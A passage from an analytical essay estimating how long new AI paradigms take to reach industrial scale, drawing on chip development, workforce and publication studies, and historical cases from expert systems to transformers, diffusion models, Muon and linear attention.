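Ho put the usual time for this stage at 18 months to two years, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. Ho credits much of the saving to OpenAI's own models, which helped engineers with the design, though OpenAI also sells the coding tool he praises. The team avoided difficult features such as stacking chips, and Ho would not promise nine months for the next one. Google's engineers had taken 15 months to design, manufacture and deploy the TPU without such models. The TPU was a much simpler chip, but its history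 suggests that urgency and a modest design can save a lot of time even without help from AI.

Not every company manages this. Shan and colleagues write that Meta and Microsoft have been working on AI chips for much longer and that their programmes have yet to succeed. People write about Jalapeño because it seems to have worked. Even then, the performance figures came from OpenAI, although the analysts watched some of the tests in its laboratory.

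Faster design would not remove the later delays. The period from OpenAI's first hires to the end of 2027 is about three and a half years, and design took 16 months of it. Established suppliers complete the later stages faster. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reached tape-out in October 2025, and the first systems were going to customers ten months later, by late August 2026. Nvidia already had factory bookings, server designs and buyers, while OpenAI had to set up most of this for the first time, with help from Broadcom and the server manufacturer Celestica.

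Software took the least time. OpenAI's engineers had several LLMs running on Jalapeño after about three months with physical chips, including DeepSeek R1, for which the company had no ready-made version of a key routine. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in under two weeks. OpenAI's coding model wrote many of the routines. But these models were well understood, and the engineers could check every answer against an Nvidia chip's output. Someone adapting a new learning algorithm might have no reference output to check against.

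OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia for that, as Axios notes. Google's first TPU had the same limit. Both companies started with inference, which was easier to specify than training and for which demand grew with every new user.

A finished chip also needs memory. Jalapeño and the latest GPUs from Nvidia and AMD all use HBM4, the newest generation of the fast memory that sits right beside the processor. Very few companies make this kind of memory, so even a newcomer with an excellent design would have to compete for it with customers who place much larger orders.

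Electricity is now the tightest limit for some of the biggest buyers. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI has enough money and floor space but is short of data-centre power, which is why it designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt. A company can install chips much faster than a utility can extend the grid, so some operators put gas turbines and other generators on site. Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, relies heavily on them because its grid connection is far behind. Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts.

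OpenAI's plans are larger still. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. The full deployment will therefore take more than four years from the agreement, even if there are no delays. But this schedule is for serving a huge number of users, and a new paradigm could have its first very large training run long before it needed a similar deployment.

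### What video games had already paid for

Chips suitable for deep learning already existed when researchers needed them. In 2012 a university group could buy a graphics card in a shop, run it from an ordinary wall socket and program it with tools that Nvidia had been improving for five years. Sales to millions of gamers had already paid for the design and the factory lines.

Without graphics cards, the delay would probably have been much longer than the time it takes to design a chip. Somebody would first have had to pay for one, and neural networks had few successes to justify the expense. Google, for example, considered special hardware for seven years before it had a reason to build any, then took 15 months to build it. The reason was speech recognition with deep networks, which researchers had got working on GPUs.

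Deep learning did run into other hardware delays. Engineers had to fit their models into a few gigabytes of memory and find ways to link cards together. Companies that wanted to offer a neural network to millions of people had to wait for cheaper inference or spend heavily on data centres. Researchers kept training better models despite these delays.

The date of the hardware milestone thus depends on the standard. By 2012, gaming cards were good enough for a laboratory to train a network. Google had efficient chips for running networks in 2015, and chips built for training followed in 2017. Even if 2017 is taken as the milestone, hardware development overlapped with the work on frameworks, which matured between 2014 and 2018. Having the 2017 chips in 2012 would have made every experiment cheaper, but researchers would still have had to write the software and learn how to make larger models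 useful.

A successor to deep learning that ran well on GPUs could begin with far more computing power than AlexNet had. One that needed its own chip would face a delay that deep learning avoided. If the TPU and Jalapeño are any guide, chips would be available in useful numbers between 15 months and three and a half years after someone agreed to pay for them.

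## Counting the people, papers and jobs

Unlike a framework or a chip, a workforce has no release date. It forms gradually, so when deep learning acquired a trained workforce depends on which people one counts.

Many researchers were already working with neural networks before 2012. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) searched Web of Science, a large index of journals and conference proceedings, for terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". For the years 2000 to 2009, it found about 20,000 publications with an author in China and around 14,000 with an author in the United States. Some of the networks were too shallow to count as deep learning, but the people who trained them already knew what layers and gradients were. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, thousands of researchers could probably follow the paper without learning a new subject.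 A paradigm with an unfamiliar core algorithm might begin with only its inventors and their students able to work on it.

### Who moved after AlexNet

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) follows 5,359 researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML, a machine-learning conference of similar standing, between 2003 and 2012. By 2013 they had been publishing for more than a decade on average. The study tracks their papers at the same two conferences until 2022.

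Its main measure, persistence, compares a researcher's papers in one year with their earlier papers. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and papers on related subjects get similar lists. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages about 41. Most researchers have more old papers than new ones, which would distort the comparison, so Bao and colleagues drew random samples of equal size and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

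Persistence does not show who moved to deep learning. Someone who swapped one statistical method for another could get a low score, and a deep-learning pioneer who simply carried on would get a high one. For closeness to deep learning, the study has a separate measure. Bao and colleagues picked out the tenth of papers whose abstracts had the highest share of deep-learning terms, and averaged their lists of numbers to get a typical deep-learning paper. They averaged each researcher's papers from 2003 to 2012 in the same way, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. With lists of only two numbers, it works like this:

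Typical deep-learning paper: (3, 4). Researcher A: (4, 3). Researcher B: (4, −3).

A: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, which is very close.

B: (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0, which is unrelated.

The 5s are the lengths of the lists, found by Pythagoras's theorem. Dividing by them means that only the direction of each list matters.

Bao and colleagues then compared researchers just above the middle of this scale with those just below it. After 2013, the group closer to deep learning averaged 1.65 papers a year at the two conferences, and the more distant group averaged 1.50. Their citations did not differ significantly. Earlier work in a related subject therefore helped a little, at least for people near the middle. The list of terms includes "transformer" and "BERT", which entered the field years after AlexNet, so the scale measures closeness to what deep learning later became.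 Someone who worked on neural networks in 2008 might look more distant than they were.

Most researchers changed direction only partly. About 60 percent of the yearly scores after 2012 lie between 25 and 50. Researchers moved about three points less for each extra paper they had published in the previous year, and those who wrote with long-standing co-authors also moved less. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile in earlier citations added less than one point. These comparisons pool all twenty years, so they may reflect a general habit of busy researchers more than a response to deep learning.

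After 2013, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a slightly lower citation rank, by about 1.8 percentile points among papers from the same conference and year. The popularity of the topics accounted for about a fifth of that citation difference. When Bao and colleagues instead matched 926 persistent researchers with 926 who had similar records but moved further, the persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, and the difference in citation rank was small enough to be due to chance.

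The timing of the citation penalty matters more for scale-up. The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022, the only year whose estimate, taken alone, is clearly different from zero. So for most of the seven years that Byrnes counts, established researchers who ignored deep learning lost little by it, at least in citations at these conferences. The field scaled up even though they had only weak reasons to hurry.

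Many of the 5,359 stopped publishing at the two conferences. In 2012, 1,398 of them published there, compared with 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, before a partial recovery to 841 in 2022. Part of the fall is due to how the group was chosen. A single paper in 2012 was enough to be included, and nobody could join afterwards, so the numbers were bound to drop. Those who left had published less, had fewer citations and had careers about two years shorter than those who stayed. After adjustment for output, persistence before 2013 does not predict who left, so there is no sign that the change of paradigm drove out the people least willing to change.

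Some researchers who left the two conferences may also have stayed in the field, moving to companies or to computer vision conferences. Bao and colleagues tried to trace 40 of them through papers posted online but gave up because most of the names matched three or more people. The main result, a penalty for persistence, would vanish if every leaver had fallen to the bottom of the citation rankings, although Bao and colleagues consider that implausible.

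Researchers who kept publishing at the two conferences worked with more new co-authors after 2013. Working with a student or colleague who already knows a new method is probably the quickest way for an experienced researcher to adopt it, since the co-author can do the parts the researcher has not learned.

Deep learning also quickly got its own conference. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others founded ICLR in 2013, and within a few years it ranked alongside NeurIPS and ICML, whose topics gradually came to resemble its own. This suggests that academia would not hold back a new paradigm for long, though ICLR's founders were prominent and well connected. Grants may have followed more slowly. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals.

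### From computer science to other fields

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) measured the spread of deep learning within computer science in *Deep learning, deep change?*. They took about 134,000 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and kept only those that also appeared in a database of published research. A program sorted the words of the abstracts into 28 topics according to which words tended to occur together, so they did not choose search terms in advance. Two of the topics were clearly about deep learning, and a paper counted as deep learning if it contained enough of the words from either.

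Deep learning's share of papers rose from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards. The share rose in nearly every branch of computer science, and most in computer vision and machine learning. Some of the increase may have arisen because more and more computer scientists were posting their papers on the website. If deep-learning researchers started doing so sooner than others, their share would have risen even without growth in the number of people working on deep learning.

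Deep learning was far less common outside computer science. Bianchini and colleagues found that in 2018, six years after AlexNet, it appeared in 2.6 percent of papers in technology (a category that includes computer science), 1.02 percent in the physical sciences and 0.3 percent in the life sciences. But in a single year, its share grew by 47 percent in the life sciences and 42 percent in the physical sciences.

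The people writing these papers also seem to have changed. In 1990 about 70 percent of neural-network papers in the life sciences also carried a computer-science label, but by 2018 only about 20 percent did. Bianchini and colleagues take this as a sign that biologists and doctors had begun to use the method for their own questions, whereas earlier papers had been collaborations with computer scientists. However, each label applies to a whole journal, so it is only indirect evidence of who wrote a paper.

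More recent figures cover AI methods in general. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, classified more than 227 million publications from 1960 to 2024. Use of AI took off around 2015 in the physical sciences and engineering and a year later elsewhere. These are the 2024 shares, among papers whose abstracts describe any research method:

- Physical sciences and engineering: 10.7 percent (23.5 percent in computer science alone)
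- Life sciences: 4.4 percent
- Health sciences: 3.8 percent
- Social sciences and humanities: 2.8 percent

One cannot subtract the 2018 figures from these to get a growth rate, because the two studies count different methods in different databases.

Two other totals make the spread look more complete, and both can be high even when most papers in most fields use no AI. *From inference to prediction* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that AI had reached more than 98 percent of 333 research fields by 2021. A field can count as reached when only a few of its members use the method. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the number of papers in the *Nature* journals that refer to AI rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. That count can include papers that criticise AI.

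Many scientists who use deep learning never train a network from scratch. They adapt a pre-trained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large dataset, to their own problem. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, used a language model to classify 6,956 natural-science papers from four open-access publishers. It classified 4,656 as using deep learning and 1,833 of those as reusing a pre-trained model, usually by adapting it to a new task. Use of deep learning grew every year from 2012, and reuse of pre-trained models grew every year from 2016.

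The study reports that papers without deep learning still outnumber papers with it in every year. That cannot be true of the same 6,956 papers, because two-thirds of them used it. Neither figure describes natural science as a whole, because Synovic and colleagues found the papers by searching for phrases such as "deep learning" and "pre-trained model". The four-year gap between when use began to grow and when reuse did is more informative, though it rests on the same automatic labels. It suggests that using deep learning came to require less skill. A biologist in 2018 could adapt a working image model, whereas one in 2013 would more often have had to build it.

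Most of this spread is diffusion, so the low shares in 2018 do not show that the workforce was still too small for large training runs.

### How a count goes wrong

The size of the deep-learning literature depends heavily on the search terms. Bianchini and colleagues published several versions of theirs:

- "Deep learning" alone: 15,085 publications
- "Deep learning" and "neural network": 219,782
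- The 30 terms they finally used: 260,459
- A list of 30 terms that included more general phrases: 639,317

Bianchini and colleagues found candidate terms by training a program on 197,439 abstracts to place words used in similar contexts close together, then taking the phrases nearest to "deep learning". Most of their final total comes from "neural network", a phrase that also covers shallow networks and sometimes networks of living nerve cells. Searching only for "deep learning" can miss relevant papers, since AlexNet's title, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, does not contain that phrase. Bianchini and colleagues report that the pattern of growth looks similar if they keep only terms beginning with "deep", so the trends they found are more reliable than their totals.

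Counts from topic models also depend on the rule used to select papers. Klinger and colleagues counted about 15,000 deep-learning papers, but a stricter version of their rule left only 1,604. They looked at samples from both sets, found them equally relevant and kept the larger set.

A language model can do better than a list of words, because it can tell a paper that uses AI from one that discusses it. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a model pick out the sentences about methods in each abstract, list the methods and decide which were AI. They checked it against 911 abstracts that people had labelled by hand, using two standard scores:

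precision = papers correctly labelled AI ÷ all papers labelled AI

recall = papers correctly labelled AI ÷ all papers that really used AI

Precision was 83 percent and recall 96 percent. Some mistakes were simple confusions over terms such as "artificial limb". The task is also hard for people, who agreed with one another on only about 75 percent of the AI labels.

The recall figure is probably too high. The check used roughly equal numbers of papers that the model had labelled as AI, other methods and no method. In the full collection, papers labelled AI are a small minority, so even rare misses among the rest can lower recall considerably. For example, if the model labels 300 of 10,000 papers as AI, is right about 249 of them and misses 97 AI papers among the other 9,700 (1 percent), recall is 249 ÷ 346, or 72 percent.

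Abstracts also leave out some mentions of AI methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a similar test on the full text of about 348,000 articles from PLOS ONE, a journal that covers many sciences. They found AI methods in 7.6 percent of the full texts but only 2.1 percent of the abstracts. The true figure may lie in between, since they did not check how often the full-text method wrongly flagged an article.

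The choice between searching full texts and searching abstracts also affects measured growth. From the years up to 2019 to the period 2020 to 2024, the share of PLOS ONE papers using AI roughly doubled in full texts, from 5.6 to 12.4 percent, but roughly quadrupled in abstracts, from 1.1 to 4.6 percent. Some of the apparent boom may therefore come from authors mentioning AI in their abstracts when they would once have mentioned it only in the methods section.

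### Did a shortage of people slow deep learning down?

Publication counts mostly cover researchers, but industrial scale also needs engineers, many of whom never publish. Course enrolments, conference attendance and job advertisements cover more of them, but these measures also have faults. Enrolment figures include the many people who drop out. Conference attendance includes recruiters and sponsors, and is limited by the size of the venue. A job advertisement shows what an employer wants, but may lead to several hires or none. Some employers also add a fashionable skill to the description of an ordinary job.

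Doctorates are a better measure of deep expertise, but their number rises slowly. A student who chose deep learning because of AlexNet and took five years would have finished around 2018. Waiting for a new generation of PhDs would therefore be enough to explain most of the seven years, but some tasks evidently did not require it. Google released photo search in 2013 and TensorFlow in 2015, before such students could have graduated, so experienced engineers and researchers must have done much of the work.

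Specialists were scarce at first. When Google bought the company formed by AlexNet's creators, it was paying more for the people than for products. But a few specialists could achieve a lot, as Baidu's speech team showed. The shortage may therefore have determined which companies adopted deep learning first without delaying the leaders much. Smaller companies and most universities probably had to wait longer.

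The timing of the growth suggests that most people entered the field after the results appeared. Bianchini and colleagues found that growth in neural-network publications slowed around 2010 and then recovered to about 20 percent a year by 2018. Researchers also shifted from citing theoretical work to citing systems that had succeeded in practice, such as AlexNet. Free online courses in machine learning are a partial exception. They had begun to attract large audiences in 2011, so some people who later moved into deep learning had learned the basics before there was much demand for it.

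Comparing regions offers a rough test of whether supply or demand mattered more. If a lack of trained people was the main obstacle, regions that already had many researchers in related subjects should have pulled ahead after 2012. Klinger and colleagues compared 451 regions and found that research in related subjects was associated with later specialisation in deep learning. But when their model included the combination of such research with local technology companies, the combination predicted specialisation and the research by itself did not. This is consistent with trained people and willing employers both being necessary. The evidence is weak, because the model explains only about 16 percent of the differences between regions, and Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that money, skills or government policy could explain the pattern.

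Job counts alone cannot show whether a shortage of people slowed deep learning. Suppose that advertisements for deep-learning engineers rise from 1,000 a year to 10,000. Employers may be competing for too few engineers, or they may be filling every post within a month. Telling these apart would require data on how long the posts stayed open, whether pay rose faster than for similar engineers, and whether companies postponed projects for lack of staff. Even then, a shortage would show only that companies wanted more people, not how much sooner the field would have matured if they had found them.

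The software frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow complicate the answer further because they let people with less training do useful work, and the additional users reported faults and wrote improvements. The frameworks matured between 2014 and 2018, while the workforce was growing fastest. The two growth curves look much alike, so we cannot tell from them which was limiting the other's growth.

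## Other AI methods that were scaled up, and some that were not

Expert systems, the main commercial AI of the 1980s, had a shortage of trained people that is much easier to see than any in deep learning. They are also a rare case of a completely different kind of AI acquiring its own software, hardware and workforce. To compare the methods fairly, we time each one from its first decisive result (AlexNet, for deep learning) to its routine use at the largest scale of the day.

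### Expert systems

An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A separate program, the inference engine, checks the rules against the facts of a case, applies one that fits, updates the facts and starts again. An expert system does not learn, because people write its rules, but companies had to find money, machines and engineers for it, as they would for a new learning paradigm.

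The decisive result was XCON, a program that checked and completed orders for VAX computers. Their maker, Digital Equipment Corporation, offered about 400 components for one model, and orders often left out parts that the machine needed. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* how he built XCON at Carnegie Mellon University. He first went to Digital about the problem in December 1978, and showed a prototype with about 250 rules the following April. By September it had about 750. Digital then tested it on the 50 most recent orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980, after less than one person-year of work on it.

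Carnegie Mellon already had OPS, a language for writing rules, and McDermott wanted a serious problem to try it on. Digital was an unusually receptive customer because AI laboratories had used its computers throughout the 1970s.

Keeping XCON up to date was harder than building it. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that nobody in Digital's maintenance group knew OPS, and that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital then set up its own training programme, with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. In about a year, it could train an engineer to maintain expert systems, although it did not expect the course to produce researchers.

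Special hardware for expert systems arrived almost at once. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, which ran badly on the shared computers of the time. Digital's PDP-10 divided its time among many users and could not address enough memory for a very large expert system. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes a company that former members of MIT's AI laboratory founded in 1980 to sell computers designed for Lisp. Symbolics could launch its first machine in 1981 because work on the design had begun at MIT in 1974. Suitable hardware was therefore nearly ready for expert systems, as it was for deep learning.

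Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could look to when judging the technology. They still invested in it, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts typical estimates of investment at about $1 billion in 1985. By then a company could buy a Lisp machine and an expert-system shell (an inference engine without the rules) and hire a consultant to write the rules.

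That makes 1985 a reasonable end date, five to six years after XCON passed its test. If the standard is wide use by large firms, the end date might instead be 1988, when *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) presented a book's worth of cases from companies such as IBM, Toyota and American Express. The start date is also debatable. Feigenbaum's group began work on Dendral, a program for working out the structure of chemical compounds, in the late 1960s, and starting there would add at least a decade.

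The industry was already shrinking by 1988. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Its training and consulting income doubled over the same period, to $25.5 million, but this offset little more than a quarter of the decline. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more buyers, and specialised Lisp machines could not keep up with them.

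*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the collapse of expert systems mainly to companies' difficulty in building the skills to use them well. Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. Relational databases, which also came out of university and company laboratories and reached the market at about the same time, became standard in large companies. For expert systems, the workforce was evidently the slowest thing to scale up, and each system a company installed added to the demand for specialists.

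### Money before a result

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build a new kind of computer for AI, whose programs would consist of logical statements. A programmer might state that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cal's father, add a rule about grandparents, and ask who Cal's grandmother is. The computer would search for an answer that followed from the statements. Such searches branch, so engineers hoped to speed them up by following many branches at once on separate processors.

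The Fifth Generation Computer Project spent about ¥54 billion over 11 budget years and ended in 1992, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the sum to $416.54 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" in speed from parallelism.

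The machines worked, but the computer industry did not want them. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give its software away to anyone who asked. According to the article, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the path chosen in 1982 had looked sensible but no longer matched the industry's direction ten years later. The newspaper also credited the project with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

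The project never had a decisive result to scale, so it was not strictly a slow scale-up. The ministry paid for machines and people in the hope that results would follow. Cyc, an American project that Doug Lenat started in 1983, made a similar bet. It set out to give a computer common sense by having people type in everyday knowledge, which Lenat expected to take about 2,000 person-years. According to Communications of the ACM, an industrial consortium gave him more than $500 million and 400 researchers. Cyc now has 30 million rules, and its company still licenses it, but it never became the general-purpose system Lenat had planned.

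### The transformer

All the remaining methods that reached scale are changes within deep learning. The largest is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) proposed for translation. Earlier language models mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this was slow because each summary depends on the one before it, so a computer cannot work on all of them at once. A transformer instead compares every word directly with every other, an operation called attention, and can do all the comparisons at the same time.

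Recurrent network, 1,000 words: 1,000 steps, one after another.

Transformer, 1,000 words: 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million comparisons, all at once.

This takes more arithmetic when the text is long, but GPUs do this kind of arithmetic well. The new design beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *MASSW* (2024), the English-to-French model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. Many university groups could have managed those 28 GPU-days of computing.

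Google released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, in 2018. On October 25, 2019, it announced that BERT would help rank search results (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). Google estimated that BERT would improve its understanding of one in ten English-language searches in the United States (*Understanding searches better than ever before*). Some of the models were too demanding for its usual hardware, so it used its TPU chips to serve search results for the first time. This came two years and four months after the transformer was published in June 2017, a short interval partly because Google already had the chips.

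BERT was not especially large. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was the largest language model when it appeared in mid-2020, and OpenAI began selling access to it within weeks. Three years is therefore a fair estimate of how long the transformer took to reach industrial scale. Alexander counts five years because he measures to the release of ChatGPT. In the additional two years, OpenAI and others learned to make such models follow instructions and hold a conversation.

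### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into a real picture, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. The mixing rule is

noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

where *a* falls from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost nothing else). Take *a* = 0.64, an original pixel of 0.5 and noise of 1:

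Noisy pixel: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.

If the network correctly estimates the noise as 1: (1 − 0.6 × 1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, the original pixel.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea of generating images by diffusion in 2015, but the pictures were poor and few people followed it up. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used it to make pictures that rivalled those from the best image generators. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which uses diffusion to make pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. Stable Diffusion, released that August, was free and ran on a good home graphics card. By the end of that summer, diffusion was the normal way to build a large image generator.

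Diffusion models took about two years to reach the largest scale of the day for image generation, counting from 2020, or seven years counting from 2015. The longer count happens to match Byrnes's figure for deep learning. The shorter one is more comparable with AlexNet, which also came long after the idea behind it. Developers of diffusion models could reuse existing image networks, frameworks and GPUs, and they had hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Their largest training runs were still smaller than those for language models.

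### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It began as an ordinary language model, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to improve how it worked through problems before answering. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek later described, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks the final answers. Suppose one of four attempts is right:

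Scores: 1, 0, 0, 0. Average: 0.25.

Right attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, so training makes its steps more likely.

Each wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes its steps less likely.

Google had an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, including its weights and a description of the method. xAI and Anthropic followed in February with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By July, *Born To Be Agentic* treated a new language model without this kind of training as an exception.

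General adoption came five months after o1, which is very fast, but that figure understates how long the method took. OpenAI must have had convincing results well before the release, and its rivals were probably working on similar ideas. Counting from an academic paper usually captures more of a method's development than counting from a product launch, so the durations for methods that companies develop in secret will look too short when compared with AlexNet's.

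The method also depended on an already trained language model. DeepSeek started from V3, which it had trained at great expense, and needed only problems with checkable answers and some extra computing time. A team without such a model would first have had to train one.

### Muon

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW, which most developers used until recently, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole table of parameters at a time. As Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, explain, it keeps the directions in which recent gradients point but makes the changes equally large in all of them. For a table of two rows and two columns, the effect might be:

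Average of recent gradients: (10, 0) and (0, 0.1).

After Muon's adjustment: (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The weak direction began a hundredth as strong as the other but now gets an equally large step. The model can therefore learn rarer patterns sooner.

According to the blogger varunneal, the optimiser Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared it with other optimisers on a model of 124 million parameters, and claimed that models trained with it learned over 30 percent more from the same data. Early in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model. The training used 5.7 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to *MuonAll* (2025). *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon matched the optimiser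 AdamW with about 52 percent of the computation, which was a strong reason to switch for a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run.

It was not obvious that Muon would work at the next size up. In April 2025 *Dion* (2025) estimated what it would have added to the training of Llama 3, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. With the existing software, Muon's calculations would have taken around 24 seconds per step:

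24 seconds × 1 million steps = 24 million seconds ≈ 278 days.

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters that it had trained with a version of Muon, as AIwire (2025) reported. Kimi K2 divides most of its parameters among many small "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Muon's adjustment takes less computation on small tables than on large ones, which probably explains much of the difference from Llama. Moonshot also had to fix a new fault that appeared with Muon, in which the scores computed in the model's attention layers could grow until training broke down. It shrank the parameters responsible whenever the scores passed a limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* reports that training then ran through 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden rise in error.

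Muon went from public proposal to use in a trillion-parameter model in less than a year. Shen and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the later models that used it. Smaller teams could switch just as easily. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model whose developers tried Muon on about 25 billion tokens, found that training was steadier and adopted it for the full run.

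Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon before efficient general software for it was available. About a year later, in June 2026, *DMuon* (2026) described a package that brought Muon's average time per training step to within 2 percent of AdamW's. Even then, users couldn't always copy Moonshot's recipe. *Motif 3* (2026) found that in its model, the recipe's fix for attention scores kept shrinking one set of parameters toward zero. Shen and colleagues also found that Muon makes fast progress early in training but tends to overshoot near the end, and their small experiments suggest switching to AdamW partway through.

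Muon was scaled up quickly mostly because it replaced so little. The network, data, chips and frameworks stayed the same, and most users still use AdamW for some of the parameters.

### State-space and linear-attention layers

Transformers need a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space or linear-attention layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, similar to that of a recurrent network, and updates it with each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Designers chose the updating rule so that a GPU can process many tokens together during training, which the older recurrent networks could not do. But a summary of fixed size must lose details of a long text.

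Researchers proposed linear attention in 2020 and an influential state-space design, S4, in 2021. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, drew most developers' interest and matched transformers of similar size on language. Adoption was uneven. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of a 456-billion-parameter model in January 2025, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October.

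Developers have since combined the method with full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined the published configuration of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention, close to the one-in-four ratio that the paper finds most common in 2026. The full-attention layers can still look up an exact detail from far back in the text. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists two more hybrids from the same year, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which combine Mamba with the transformer.

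If Kimi K3 is taken as the end point, scaling up the method took two years and seven months from Mamba, or about six years from the first linear attention. In that time, the method became part of the transformer rather than replacing it.

### Capsules and neuromorphic chips

Some methods with promising results and well-known supporters did not reach this stage. In October 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version of capsule networks. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, while a capsule outputs several, which can describe an object's position and angle as well as whether it is there. Capsules for parts, such as a nose and a mouth, send predictions to capsules for wholes, such as a face. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens the connection and repeats the calculation.

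Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, but they got 10.6 percent of small colour photographs wrong, about the same error rate as ordinary networks had when researchers first tried them on those pictures. They were also slow. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google used capsules as their main example of a method that existing frameworks and accelerators handled badly. Researchers still publish papers on capsules, but no leading model of 2026 is known to use them.

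Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely than GPUs do. Their artificial neurons send brief electrical spikes and use little power between spikes. IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million of them in 2014. Intel introduced its Loihi chip in 2017 and by 2024 had built Hala Point, a research machine with 1.15 billion neurons. One obstacle is that these neurons are hard to train. Each one either fires or does not, so a small change to a parameter usually leaves the output the same and gives no useful gradient. Researchers have to substitute an approximation. The chips remain useful mainly for research and for small devices that must run on very little power. Developers of large language models still train them on GPUs, TPUs and similar accelerators.

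### Are scale-up times falling?

| Method | Start | End | Duration | What it reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Late 1979, XCON passes its test | About 1985 | 5–6 years | Lisp, OPS, existing computers |
| Cyc | 1983, no decisive result | Not reached | 43 years so far | Lisp, logic |
| Fifth Generation project | 1982, no decisive result | Not reached by 1992 | 10 years, then stopped | Logic programming, Japan's computer makers |
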